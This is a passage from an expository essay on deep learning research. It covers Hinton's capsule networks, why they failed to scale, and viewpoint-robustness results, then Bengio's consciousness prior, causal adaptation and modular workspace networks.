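A graphics program starts from a shape and its pose (its position, size and orientation) and calculates the pixels. Hinton wanted a vision system that would do the reverse and work out the shape and pose from the pixels. He had worked on versions of this idea since about 2000. In 2011 he built an early capsule system, but people had to supply its transformation matrices by hand, whereas the 2017 network learned them.

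A capsule is a group of neurons whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length stands for the probability that some object or part is present, and its direction stands for properties such as tilt, width or thickness. Every capsule i in one layer predicts the output of every capsule j in the next:

û_{j|i} = W_ij u_i

Here u_i is the output of capsule i, and W_ij is a learned matrix for the spatial relation between the part and the whole. The pose of a nose predicts the pose of a face, and so does the pose of a mouth. If the two predictions match, there is probably a face, because two vectors with many components rarely match by accident. If they don't, the picture contains a nose and a mouth but not in the right arrangement.

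Routing by agreement is the procedure that uses these matches to decide how much of its output each lower capsule sends to each upper one. Every pair of capsules has a score b_ij, which usually starts at zero. Each pass then has four steps:

1. Turn the scores into coupling weights that add up to 1 for each lower capsule: c_ij = exp(b_ij) / Σ_k exp(b_ik).
2. Add up the weighted predictions for each upper capsule: s_j = Σ_i c_ij û_{j|i}.
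3. Squash the total so that its length stays below 1 and its direction stays the same: v_j = (‖s_j‖² / (1 + ‖s_j‖²)) · (s_j / ‖s_j‖).
4. Raise the score of every pair whose prediction matched the result: b_ij ← b_ij + û_{j|i} · v_j.

For example, the lower layer might find a loop and a straight stroke, which could form a 9 or a 6 depending on their arrangement. If each vector has two components, the loop and the stroke might both predict (2, 0) for the 9. For the 6, the loop might predict (0, 2) and the stroke (0, −1), so their predictions disagree.

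In the first pass, all the weights are ½. The total for the 9 is (2, 0), and its squashed length is 4/5, or 0.80. The total for the 6 is only (0, 0.5) because its two predictions partly cancel, and its squashed length is 0.25/1.25, or 0.20. Step 4 multiplies each prediction by the corresponding result, so the loop's score for the 9 rises by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and its score for the 6 rises by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The stroke's score for the 9 also rises by 1.6, but its score for the 6 falls by 0.2. In the next pass, the loop's weight on the 9 is therefore exp(1.6) / (exp(1.6) + exp(0.4)), or 0.77.

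| Pass | Loop's weight on the 9 | Stroke's weight on the 9 | Length of the 9 | Length of the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

Sabour and colleagues recommended three passes. By then both parts send nearly all their output to the 9. The researchers thought of the strong connections that remain as a parse tree, like the diagram of a sentence, that shows which parts belong to which wholes in this picture.

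Routing changes only the coupling weights, and it starts again for every image. The matrices W_ij are learned through ordinary training, with labels and backpropagation. The training penalty pushes the length of the right digit's capsule above 0.9 and the lengths of the others below 0.1. A smaller second penalty makes the network redraw the digit from the winning capsule's 16 numbers, so those numbers have to describe how somebody wrote it. Changing the numbers one at a time showed that one of the 16 nearly always controlled the redrawn digit's width. Others controlled features such as the length of the tail on a 2.

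### What capsules achieved in 2017 and 2018

The main test was MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of handwritten digits, 10,000 of them for testing. The capsule network, with 8.2 million parameters, got 0.25% of the test digits wrong, while a convolutional network with 35.4 million parameters got 0.39% wrong, a difference of 14 digits. This was an excellent score for such a shallow network, but other results in the same paper suggest that routing contributed little to it. The error was 0.29% with a single routing pass, which leaves all the coupling weights equal. Without the redrawing penalty, three passes did no better than one.

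Two harder tests favoured capsules more clearly. In the first, both kinds of network trained on digits that were shifted but otherwise unaltered, until each scored about 99.2% on such digits. They were then tested on digits with small random rotations, stretches and skews, and the capsule network got 79% right and the convolutional network 66%. In the second test, each picture contained two overlapping digits, whose bounding boxes overlapped by 80% on average. The capsule network had an error of 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for the convolutional network, which had more than twice as many parameters. Routing did help in this test, since the capsule network's error was 7.5% with only one pass of routing.

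Capsule networks did worse on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Seven of them voting together had an error of 10.6%, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on it. Sabour and colleagues explained that capsules do best when they can account for everything in a picture, and the backgrounds in these photographs vary too much for a network of reasonable size to model. Capsules also assume at most one thing of each type at each location. Both limitations are likely to be a problem for a system that has to deal with scenes such as a street or a kitchen.

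A few months later, *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) gave each capsule a separate number for presence and a 4 × 4 matrix M for pose. A lower capsule's prediction, or vote, is now V_ij = M_i W_ij. If the camera moves, the pose of every part changes by the same transformation T, so M_i becomes T M_i and each vote becomes T M_i W_ij = T V_ij. Votes that agreed before still agree without any change to W_ij, so in principle the network needs no new examples to recognise the object from the new angle.

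The routing also changed, and now found tight clusters of votes using expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method that alternates between assigning points to clusters and re-estimating the clusters. The test was smallNORB, a set of photographs of toy animals, people, planes, cars and trucks, all the same matte green, taken from 162 camera angles. The best capsule network had an error rate of 1.4%, 45% lower than the best earlier result of 2.56%. It had 310,000 parameters, while a convolutional network with 4.2 million had an error rate of 5.2%. A capsule network with only 68,000 parameters also beat the best earlier result.

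Hinton and colleagues also tested the claim about viewpoints. They trained a convolutional network and a capsule network on a narrow range of angles, stopping the capsule network's training when it matched the convolutional network's performance on those angles. They then tested both on the remaining angles. When the toys were shown from new sides, error rose from 3.7% to 20% for the convolutional network and to 13.5% for the capsule network. The capsule network made about a third fewer mistakes on the new views, but its error still more than tripled, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge of shape would carry over automatically.

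In 2017, Hinton and his coauthors compared research on capsules to research on recurrent networks for speech recognition at the start of the century. They said the approach probably needed "a lot more small insights" before it could outperform a highly developed technology. In 2018, they planned to build an efficient version and test it on ImageNet.

### Why they did not scale

Many groups took up capsule networks, but some had to reconstruct them first because Hinton and colleagues had not released their code, a problem noted in *Avoiding Implementation Pitfalls of "Matrix Capsules with EM Routing"* (2019). Capsule networks performed poorly on large images. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues put the best capsule variant's accuracy on ImageNet at 60.07%, counting only the first guess, against 90.88% for the best transformers and 90.02%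 for the best convolutional networks. The comparison is a little unfair because the leading models were far larger and learned from far more data, but 60% is roughly what Hinton's network with Krizhevsky and Sutskever had scored in 2012.

Mitterreiter and colleagues trained capsule networks with 121 different architectures on digits and on CIFAR-10, and found none of the parse trees that the design was meant to produce.

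A parse tree is informative only if the same part can be assigned to different wholes in different images. A loop, for example, belongs to a 9 in one image and a 6 in another. The researchers measured how much each capsule's routing varied across images. In a typical network with 16 capsules in each middle layer, each capsule in the second and third layers had, in effect, fewer than two possible destinations. The routing was almost the same for every image, so it contained hardly any information about a particular one. The pattern of active capsules also changed when the researchers rotated or stretched an image, although the parse tree should stay the same when the parts and wholes do.

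They also found that many capsules died, meaning that their output stayed close to zero for every image. In the fourth layer of the same network, 63% of the capsules were dead, which left about six to tell ten digits apart. In other experiments the figure reached 84%.

The cause is in the training equations. A capsule i in a middle layer has output u_i, and g_j is the effect of its prediction û_{j|i} on the error. The chain rule makes the change in the matrix W_ij proportional to g_j times u_i, and the change in u_i proportional to the sum of g_j times W_ij. If the capsule's output is close to zero, its matrices barely change. If the matrices are also close to zero, nothing pushes the output back up, so the capsule stays in this state. The top layer avoids this because the labels force each of its capsules to respond to something. The labels don't do this for the middle layers, and adding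 layers makes the problem worse.

This is a very bad result for a design meant to build up objects from parts over many layers. Perhaps the most damaging finding is that accuracy went up when Mitterreiter and colleagues switched routing off and fixed all the coupling weights at the same value. Earlier studies they cite had also found that routing did not improve classification, and that removing it made networks more robust to rotated and stretched digits, the test on which capsules had looked best in 2017. The experiments mostly concern the original routing method, and somebody could still find a better one, but Mitterreiter and colleagues expected other methods with the same kind of coupling weights to have similar trouble.

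Researchers have continued to work on capsule networks. *MSPCaps* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2025) reported better accuracy than earlier capsule networks, but its largest model had only 10.9 million parameters. The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and pictures of house numbers, all of which the first capsule network paper had used eight years earlier, and a set of clothing pictures similar to MNIST.

### Did the hardware decide it?

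One can accept all the poor results for capsules and still attribute them to the tools rather than the idea. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Capsules are a plausible example of an idea that lost because it did not suit them.

Paul Barham and Michael Isard, two engineers at Google, found that capsules ran poorly on the hardware most researchers used. As they explain in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (2019), capsule operations run reasonably well on an ordinary processor, but nearly all research uses GPUs and similar chips. The software for those chips gets its speed from a small number of routines that experts have tuned by hand, such as the one for standard convolutions, and anything else runs much more slowly. Barham and Isard tried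 tools that write new routines automatically, but after an hour's search, one of these produced a routine for an ordinary convolution that was still eight times slower than it should have been. The best way to run capsules was to rearrange the data to fit existing routines, which meant copying about a hundred times more of it than necessary. They concluded that the tools were holding back research on new ideas. *Learning with Capsules* (2022), a survey, added that faster routing would not be enough, because computing the votes is slow too.

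Some of that inefficiency comes from the method itself, though, and would remain on any chip. Without weight sharing, each pair of capsules in neighbouring layers needs its own matrix. If 1,000 capsules feed 1,000 others and each has 16 numbers, one layer needs 1,000 × 1,000 × 16 × 16, or 256 million, weights. An attention layer for the same vectors needs about a thousand, because it applies the same few 16 × 16 matrices to all of them. Matrix capsules and weight sharing reduce the number of weights a good deal, but from a very high starting point.

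Bad tools can explain why nobody trained an enormous capsule network, and why researchers who might have found the missing insights went elsewhere. But capsules also became inactive in networks small enough for anyone to train, and those networks did better with the routing turned off, which bad tools can't explain. So the tools probably weren't the main reason for the failure, though they probably made it quicker and more complete.

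### The relative that succeeded

The transformer appeared in June 2017, a few months before the first capsule paper, and its attention layers have much in common with routing. Both use products between vectors to calculate, afresh for each input, how strongly to connect those vectors. Sabour and colleagues described routing as a kind of attention, and Hinton and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that it runs in the opposite direction. A transformer divides each output's attention among the inputs, while a capsule network divides each input's vote among the outputs.

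In routing, the weights leaving each capsule add up to 1, so an upper capsule can end up with next to nothing. Attention instead makes the weights coming into each output add up to 1, so every output always receives something. Mitterreiter and colleagues concluded that this is why attention avoids the problem of dying capsules. The 2025 network by Hu and colleagues replaces repeated routing with a single calculation that closely resembles attention.

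Hinton's idea that a network should choose its connections anew for every picture caught on in someone else's version, without the explicit poses and the tree of parts and wholes that he wanted to build in.

In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google brought transformers to computer vision with the vision transformer. It cuts a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each square into a vector, adds a learned code for its position, and passes the vectors through the same kind of layers that transformers use for text. Any square can attend to any other from the first layer. The model has to learn from data most of the assumptions about images that are built into a convolutional network.

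When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, the Vision Transformer did worse than convolutional networks of similar size. When it was first trained on about 300 million pictures from an internal Google collection, it did better than they did and scored 88.55% on ImageNet. An inductive bias reduces the data a network needs, so it is useful when data is scarce. With enough data, the network can learn what the designer would have built in, and can get right what the designer would have got slightly wrong. This closely matches Sutton's lesson, and it explains the record of capsules fairly well. They had a stronger bias than convolutional networks, and they did best on images of toys and digits, where a strong bias was most useful and easiest to get right.

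The gap in favour of transformers was never large. The two ImageNet records that Mitterreiter and colleagues quote are less than one percentage point apart, and designers of convolutional networks have since borrowed freely from transformers. A high score on ImageNet also doesn't refute Hinton's argument, because people tend to photograph things from the usual angles, so a network can score very well without having learned to handle unusual ones.

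### Unusual viewpoints in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary vision networks still have the weakness that Hinton pointed to. In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,618 detailed 3D models of everyday things and rendered those they used for testing 5,000 times each, with different camera positions, lighting and backgrounds. They tested 20 networks, both convolutional and transformer, on 100 categories. In every network, the camera's distance and its height above the object were among the three main causes of error, regardless of the network's ImageNet score. Very high and very low angles did the most harm, and the researchers suspect that such views are rare in the training pictures. All 20 networks were trained only on ImageNet's standard set, so the test can't show whether more data would fix this weakness.

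An earlier study, *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), is more informative about that. The researchers showed people and networks an object turned to an odd angle and asked them to choose between two names, so guessing would give 50%. People got 98.9% right. The best pure vision network got 70.1%, even though it had learned from 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. The researchers chose about half of the rotated images because another network got them wrong, which makes the test harder for networks. On the other half, the best network still got only 82%.

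They also tested models that combine vision and language. Versions of GPT-4 and Claude did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, nearly the same as people. Gemini is a transformer, not a capsule network, so one general-purpose model from 2024 had more or less solved this particular test without any of the structure Hinton thought necessary.

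When the experimenters flashed the picture for a fraction of a second, people's accuracy on rotated objects fell towards the level of the networks, though they still made different mistakes from the networks. The drop suggests that recognising an object from an odd view takes extra processing after the first glance. Hinton's repeated passes of routing were an attempt at something similar.

The problem is most serious in robots. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) describes models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements, and cites a test in which their success rate fell from over 90% to below 30% when the camera was moved. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested how well vision-language models could judge how far along a task was, and most did considerably worse when the example they were given for comparison showed the task from a different angle. Small and medium-sized models lost the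 most, which suggests that size helps. But even for GPT-5, extra reasoning brought only modest gains when the viewpoint changed, and often worsened its performance when the viewpoint stayed the same.

Models also differ a lot. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found that some large vision models, such as Meta's DINOv3, stayed fairly reliable as the viewpoint changed, while others, such as Google's SigLIP2, became much less reliable at extreme angles. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) used a classic psychological task, deciding whether two pictures show the same object rotated. Large models could do it, but success depended on their architecture, their training method, and the layer the researchers examined.

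The best evidence on what was missing comes from Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*. Their test showed three pictures, two of the same object from different angles and one of a different object, and the task was to pick the odd one out. Many of the objects were abstract shapes, so knowing what familiar objects look like didn't help. On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, more than 300 people averaged 78.9%. DINOv2, a strong model that had learned from separate pictures, scored 28.5%. A network called VGGT scored 83.0%, not significantly different from people, without being trained on the task.

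VGGT is a large transformer with no built-in geometry. It is trained to estimate depth and camera positions from several pictures of the same scene. Its first stage is DINOv2, so the same visual features that gave 28.5% were enough for human-level performance once further layers had learned to relate one view to another. Bonnen and colleagues also found that VGGT's confidence was lowest for the objects people found hardest.

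Hinton was right that networks trained on single labelled pictures would be poor at new viewpoints, and in 2026 many of them still are, but he was wrong that the remedy had to be a new architecture. The exponential growth he warned of did not occur in the form he described, because a generic network can learn how views relate and apply that to shapes it has never seen. The training signal made the difference, and it closely resembles LeCun's example of the moving head. The leading general-purpose models of late 2026 are much stronger than most of the systems in these studies, so the remaining failures may be smaller than the figures suggest.

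### GLOM and the Forward-Forward algorithm

Hinton kept both doubts. In 2021 he proposed GLOM, another design for representing parts and wholes, but without routing. Each small region of the picture has its own stack of vectors, one for the tiny feature there, one for the part it belongs to, one for the whole object, and so on. Regions repeatedly adjust their vectors to match those of similar regions nearby. In a picture of a face, all the regions of the nose should settle on the same vector at the level of parts, and all the regions of the face on the same vector at the level of objects. These islands of agreement form the parse tree, so there are no capsules that go unused when their objects are absent. Hinton presented GLOM as an idea, not a working system, and Mitterreiter and colleagues still listed it as unimplemented in 2023.

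Hinton proposed an alternative to backpropagation, the Forward-Forward algorithm, in December 2022, more than five years after the Axios interview. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. One pass uses real data and the other uses false data, such as a picture of a 7 with the label 3. Each layer learns to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data. Hinton measured the response by the sum of the squared activities of the layer's units, Σ y², and trained the layer to push this sum above a threshold for real data and below it for false data. Because each layer has its own training objective, no error has to travel back from one layer to another. Each layer also rescales its output to a standard length before passing it on, since otherwise the next layer could distinguish real data from false by the length alone.

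The method roughly matched backpropagation on MNIST in simple networks, but it was somewhat worse on CIFAR-10, and it was slower. Hinton recommended it as a possible model of learning in the cortex and as a way to use very low-power hardware, but he did not expect it to replace backpropagation where power was plentiful. Backpropagation still trains the leading models of 2026. By 2023, Hinton had come to suspect that backpropagation was a better learning algorithm than the brain's.

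## Yoshua Bengio: the consciousness prior and deliberate reasoning

Bengio thought that large networks trained by backpropagation lacked a way to reason deliberately about a few things at a time. In September 2017 he proposed a way to do this that borrowed from the science of consciousness. However, he had said in 2015 that bigger networks were better, and he trained all the designs described below by backpropagation.

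### What he meant by consciousness

In *The Consciousness Prior*, Bengio (2017) counted a mental process as conscious if people can report it in words. This is narrower than the common use of "consciousness" for subjective experience, such as what it is like to feel pain, and he later added that he was not studying the self or subjective perception. *Consciousness prior* (2021), a note on his work by the research group Choe Lab, explains that by "conscious" he means conscious and deliberate effort.

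The idea comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene later developed. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain run at the same time without our awareness. A few pieces of information gain access to a small shared workspace, which broadcasts them to all the other processes. People are conscious of whatever is in the workspace, and it strongly affects what they notice, remember and do next.

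In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) used driving as an example. Someone driving home from work can chat with a passenger because the driving is automatic. If roadworks block the usual route, the driver has to think about where to go and may ask the passenger to be quiet, because the workspace can hold only one train of thought at a time.

Bengio was interested in why such a narrow bottleneck would be useful to a learner. He argued that it suits a world in which most of what is worth knowing comes in small pieces, each about a few things. The "prior" in the name refers to this assumption.

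### Why a bigger brain was not enough

Bengio gave his fullest account of deep learning's shortcomings on 11 December 2019 in a lecture at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019). On one of the first slides, he asked "Just get a bigger brain?" He answered that deep learning was still far from human-level AI because it needed too many examples, depended on human labels and made stupid errors.

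He described the gap using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms. System 1 is fast, intuitive and hard to put into words, as when someone recognises a dog or a Go player sees that a move is good. System 2 is slow, deliberate and step-by-step, as in planning or programming. Bengio thought that deep learning in 2019 did System 1 tasks well and that System 2 was its future.

The main symptom was that systems failed when the test data differed from the training data. The standard theory of machine learning assumes that both come from the same distribution, so that each kind of example is equally common in both. Researchers usually ensure this by shuffling all their data before setting some aside for the test. According to TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019), a report on the lecture, Bengio objected that shuffling destroys information about how the world changes. He wanted systems to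 learn from those changes, because any system that acts in the world will keep encountering them.

Bengio was particularly concerned with systematic generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. His example was a person trapped in a car who breaks the window with a headrest. Someone who has never seen this done can still think of it, because they know that headrests come off and that hard objects break glass. Goyal and Bengio argued that even an infinite amount of data from the training distribution will not contain such a combination if its probability under that distribution is zero.

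This is a good argument against scale alone when the data come from one narrow source, such as a single video game. It is much weaker for text from the whole web, where somebody has probably described using a headrest to escape from a car. More data can also be more varied, which leaves fewer situations that are new.

Bengio wanted a neural network to learn some of the strengths of older, rule-based AI, such as variables and small, exchangeable pieces of knowledge. He did not want to go back to rule-based AI itself, and he rejected the label "hybrid" when an audience member applied it to his plan. He argued that hand-written rules do not scale and deal badly with uncertainty, and that even a good reasoner needs fast intuition to suggest which of the countless possible steps to try.

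### From a large unconscious state to a single thought

The proposed system has two internal states of very different sizes. In the notation of the revised paper, a recurrent network F reads the observation x at time t and updates a large unconscious state h:

h_t = F(x_t, h_{t−1})

The unconscious state, h, contains everything the system might think about. If a robot is watching a ball roll towards the edge of a table, h may include the ball's position, speed and colour, the table, the lighting and the noise outside.

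An attention process C then selects a few elements of h to form the conscious state c:

c_t = C(h_t, c_{t−1}, m_{t−1}, z_t)

Here the selection might be the ball, its speed and the edge. It depends on the previous thought, c_{t−1}, so one thought can lead to the next, and on the contents of memory, m_{t−1}. The random numbers z_t let the system try different interpretations or plans from the same starting point. Finally, the system may store the thought:

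m_t = M(m_{t−1}, c_t)

A conscious state is useful only if its few elements support a statement that is true, very probable or helpful for a decision. For example, "The ball will fall off the table" is a strong prediction even though it leaves out nearly everything in h. Bengio compared a thought to a sentence for this reason, and he suggested that another network could translate conscious states into sentences. The translation would lose something, since people can picture things they struggle to describe.

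This design also deals with the problem that made LeCun's video predictions blurry. Bengio's example was a pile of blocks about to topple. Nobody can predict where every block will land, so a network that has to predict the pixels will do badly. But it may be easy to predict whether the blocks will fall off the table, and a system that chooses what to predict can limit itself to that. LeCun later adopted a similar idea.

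### How such a system might learn

Bengio proposed a verifier network V to check thoughts against what happened later. It takes the current unconscious state and a thought stored k steps earlier, and computes a score V(h_t, c_{t−k}) for how well they fit. If a robot predicted that a ball would fall and the ball is now on the floor, the score should be high.

To make the comparison, the system has to match each prediction to the right object. Bengio therefore gave each element a key, which works like a name, as well as a value. The prediction might have the key "ball" and the value "on the floor". If the ball has stopped at the edge instead, the key still matches but the value doesn't, and the system can learn from its mistake. Without a separate key, it might not connect the two descriptions to the same ball. Transformers also use keys and values in their attention layers.

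The harder problem is teaching the system what to attend to. Suppose attention selects some elements, B, and uses them to predict others, A. Training could raise log P(A|B), the logarithm of the probability that the system gives to what actually happened. That would improve the predictions and the unconscious state, but it would ruin the attention, because the easiest way to get a high score is to choose something trivial to predict, such as that the wall in front of the robot will stay white.

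Bengio suggested rewarding variety in what the agent attends to, and thought the agent's reward for acting well should ultimately train its attention. But he called the right objective an open question. This is a serious gap, because the main purpose of the proposed mechanism is to choose what to think about.

### The sparse factor graph

The mathematical form of the assumption is a sparse factor graph. Let S be a set of variables V_1 to V_n that describe a situation. A factor graph writes the probability of any combination of their values as a product of factors, each of which depends on a subset S_j of the variables:

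P(S) = (1/Z) · ∏_j f_j(S_j)

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Any distribution can take this form, if necessary with a single factor that includes every variable. The graph is sparse if every factor involves only a few variables.

Suppose 20 yes-or-no variables describe a room, including whether the switch is on, the power is working and the lamp is lit. A full table of probabilities needs an entry for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. If 30 factors of three variables each are enough to describe how the variables depend on one another, each factor needs 2³ = 8 entries, for a total of 240.

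Now suppose somebody rewires the lamp so that it lights when the switch is off. In the factor graph, only the factor for switch, power and lamp has to change, and it has eight entries, whereas the probability of almost every combination in the full table may change. A few dozen observations could be enough to correct eight numbers, but not a million separate ones. The learner still has to work out which factor changed, but that is manageable with 30 candidates.

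In his lecture, Bengio called the general form of this idea the localized change hypothesis. An action happens at one place and time, so it should directly affect only a few variables or mechanisms, and any other changes follow from those. As evidence, he pointed out that people can usually explain a change in one sentence, such as "somebody rewired the lamp".

The benefit depends on having the right variables. Goyal and Bengio pointed out that "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" makes a strong prediction from very few concepts, while such rules are very hard to find for individual pixels. A rewired lamp changes pixels across the whole image. The system therefore has to learn an encoder that turns pixels into variables such as "lamp" and "switch". Bengio hoped the prior would help, because training would favour encoders whose variables have simple relations.

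Bengio expected these variables to depend on one another, while some other researchers expected them to be independent. Forks and knives, for example, tend to appear together, and much of what we know consists of connections like that.

The factor graph also explains why a small workspace might be enough. If each factor involves three variables, a reasoner can work on those three and then move to a connected factor. Reaching a distant conclusion takes many such steps, which fits the slow, sequential character of System 2.

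### Two versions and no experiments

The 2017 version of *The Consciousness Prior* was a short sketch. It covered the two states, the attention process that links them, the requirement that a thought be true or useful, and the connection with language. The revision of 1 December 2019, posted ten days before the NeurIPS lecture, added the comparison with System 1 and System 2, a proper account of global workspace theory, the memory, the formula for the factor graph, and the use of keys and values.

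Neither version contains any experiments. In the revision, Bengio recommended starting with toy tasks, because they run quickly and the researcher already knows which concepts the system should discover. He also suggested leaving language out at first, so that any concepts the system found would come from the training method and not from human descriptions. His group largely followed this advice, while the most successful systems of the period learned from enormous amounts of text.

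### Finding causes from the speed of learning

In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019), Bengio, Deleu and colleagues ran an early test of the claim that a learner with the right structure adapts faster. They used the speed of adaptation to find out which of two variables causes the other.

Rain makes people open umbrellas, but opening umbrellas does not make it rain. Records of the two from one city can't show this by themselves, because a model can describe the same data in either direction:

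P(A, B) = P(A) · P(B|A) = P(B) · P(A|B)

If A is rain and B is umbrellas, the first form follows the direction of cause and effect. Both forms fit the original data equally well. If the weather then changes, P(A) changes, but P(B|A) stays the same because people still respond to rain as before. In the other form, both P(B) and P(A|B) have to change.

In the experiment, A and B each had ten possible values. P(A) then has 9 free numbers, since the tenth follows from the rest, and P(B|A) has 10 × 9 = 90. After a change in the cause, the correct model has to relearn 9 numbers, while the wrong model has to relearn all 99. Bengio and colleagues ran the test 10,000 times with different distributions. The correct model typically adapted faster, and its lead was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples, though the wrong model caught up with enough new data.

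They then used this lead as a training signal. The learner first gave each direction a probability of one half. After each change, it compared how well the two models had predicted the new data while adapting, and shifted probability towards the better one. It made the comparison during adaptation because the evidence about causes is strongest when the learner has seen only a few examples. It settled on the correct direction within 500 changes.

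The group called the work "only a first step", and its experiments were limited in scope. In most of them, the learner was given the variables. In the one where it had to find them, a rotation had mixed the true variables, and the encoder had to learn only the angle.

The claim does not hold in general, because the correct model's advantage depends on what changes. If the change affects how B responds to A, the correct model has to relearn 90 numbers instead of 9, and its advantage over the wrong one nearly disappears. Le Priol and Bengio (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, confirmed a large advantage when the cause changes. When the effect changes, they found cases in which the model with the wrong direction adapts faster, "falsifying the initial hypothesis". A later comparison, *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022), reported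 that causal models adapted slightly faster than other structured models, with the updates concentrated in the modules that had changed.

### Recurrent Independent Mechanisms

In another line of work, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues built the modules by dividing a recurrent network into several smaller networks that run separately most of the time (*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, 2019). They had in mind scenes such as bouncing balls, where each ball follows its own path and affects another only when the two collide.

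At each step, every module uses attention to compare the current input with a row of zeros that stands for "nothing relevant". The modules that give the zeros the least attention become active, up to a fixed number. Only these read the input and update their state, and they can also collect information from the other modules. Training by backpropagation determines what each module specialises in.

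In the simplest test, the network read a short string of characters, followed by a series of blank inputs, and then had to repeat the string. It was trained with 50 blanks and tested with 200. The modular network still made essentially no errors, with a cross-entropy of 0.00 (an error measure where zero is perfect). An LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, had done equally well with 50 blanks, but its error rose to 3.56 or more with 200. A transformer's error was 0.54, and that of a DeepMind network with several interacting memories was 0.13. In the modular network, the modules that stored the string could stay inactive during the blanks, so a longer wait did not affect them.

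A harder test used handwritten digits from MNIST, which the network read one pixel at a time. It was trained on 14 by 14 pixel images and then tested on larger ones. The table shows the percentage it got right.

| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six modules, four active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| Six modules, five active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| Six modules, all active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
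| LSTM with 600 units | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

With four active modules, the design beat the transformer by almost 22 points on pictures of 19 by 19 pixels, although the transformer was slightly better at 16 by 16. This fits Bengio's theory, which predicts a benefit when the test differs from the training. But the advantage evidently depended a lot on the settings. With five active modules, the design did worse than the transformer at every size. Its accuracy on the 19 by 19 pictures also fell and then rose again as more modules became active, which is hard to explain by the theory.

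Goyal and colleagues also trained the network on videos of four bouncing balls and tested it on videos with six to eight. It predicted the balls' movements substantially better than an LSTM, and doubling the LSTM from 256 to 512 units hardly changed the gap. This directly tested whether size could replace structure, but the test was very limited, and GPT-2 had already shown what a much larger increase in size could do.

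### A shared workspace

In the 2019 network, active modules could read directly from any other module. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021), Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues replaced these direct reads with a design closer to Baars's theory, in which modules compete to write into a small number of memory slots and every module then reads from the slots. In a transformer, each position in the input counts as a module.

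The arrangement also saves computation. If 1,000 modules all attend to one another, the network compares a million pairs at each step. With eight slots, it makes 8,000 comparisons for writing and another 8,000 for reading.

One test used CATER, a set of videos in which objects move on a grid of 36 squares and sometimes cover one another. The network had to predict where a particular object ended up. An ordinary transformer got 70.83% right and a transformer with a workspace got 71.33%. Results varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points from run to run, so this is hardly an improvement.

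The bouncing balls gave a much clearer result. The score measured how well the network kept the balls apart in its internal state, with 1 being perfect and 0 about chance. An earlier modular network scored 0.276. With a workspace of five slots the score was 0.915, and with eight it was 0.891, but with ten it fell to 0.351. That drop is some of the best evidence for the bottleneck, because a workspace with too much room should put less pressure on the modules to divide up the work. With only two slots the score was 0.154, worse than with no workspace at all, so the designer has to get the size about right.

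In tests where the network learned one Atari game and then another, adding a workspace improved the typical score on each by a little over 10%. Bengio was very optimistic about these results. In a March 2021 statement that Choe Lab reproduced, he traced the workspace models back to his 2017 paper. He wrote that transformers "were just the beginning of a great adventure" and predicted a significant turn in the style of deep learning.

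### The objection that the tasks were small

Results on digits, simulated balls and old video games are weak evidence for a claim about human-level intelligence. By the time of the workspace paper, GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Nobody had shown that Bengio's modules would improve such a system, or that they would keep their advantage over a much larger ordinary network.

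Goyal and Bengio cited GPT-3 and wrote that larger datasets and more computing power were "important but insufficient without additional inductive biases". They described a prior as training data in disguise. In slides for a February 2020 talk, *Deep Learning for System 2 Processing*, Bengio (2020) argued that stronger priors can exponentially reduce the number of examples needed. The benefit should therefore appear in new situations with few examples, and small experiments can test for it there.

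He also appealed to the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no learning method is best across all possible problems, so every learner needs some assumptions. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the assumptions already built into transformers are too weak. Goyal and Bengio's position was also milder than the slogan about a bigger brain. They granted that the advantage of even a good prior may shrink on very large datasets, and in their conclusion they listed scaling up networks among the other ways to close the gap with human thought.

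The most damaging evidence came from Bengio's own group. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) trained about 20,000 small networks on artificial problems made of 2 to 32 rules. In one kind of problem, each rule combined two numbers in a different way, and the input specified which rule applied. Some networks were a single block, and others had one module for each rule. In one version of the modular networks, the researchers assigned each module to its rule by hand.

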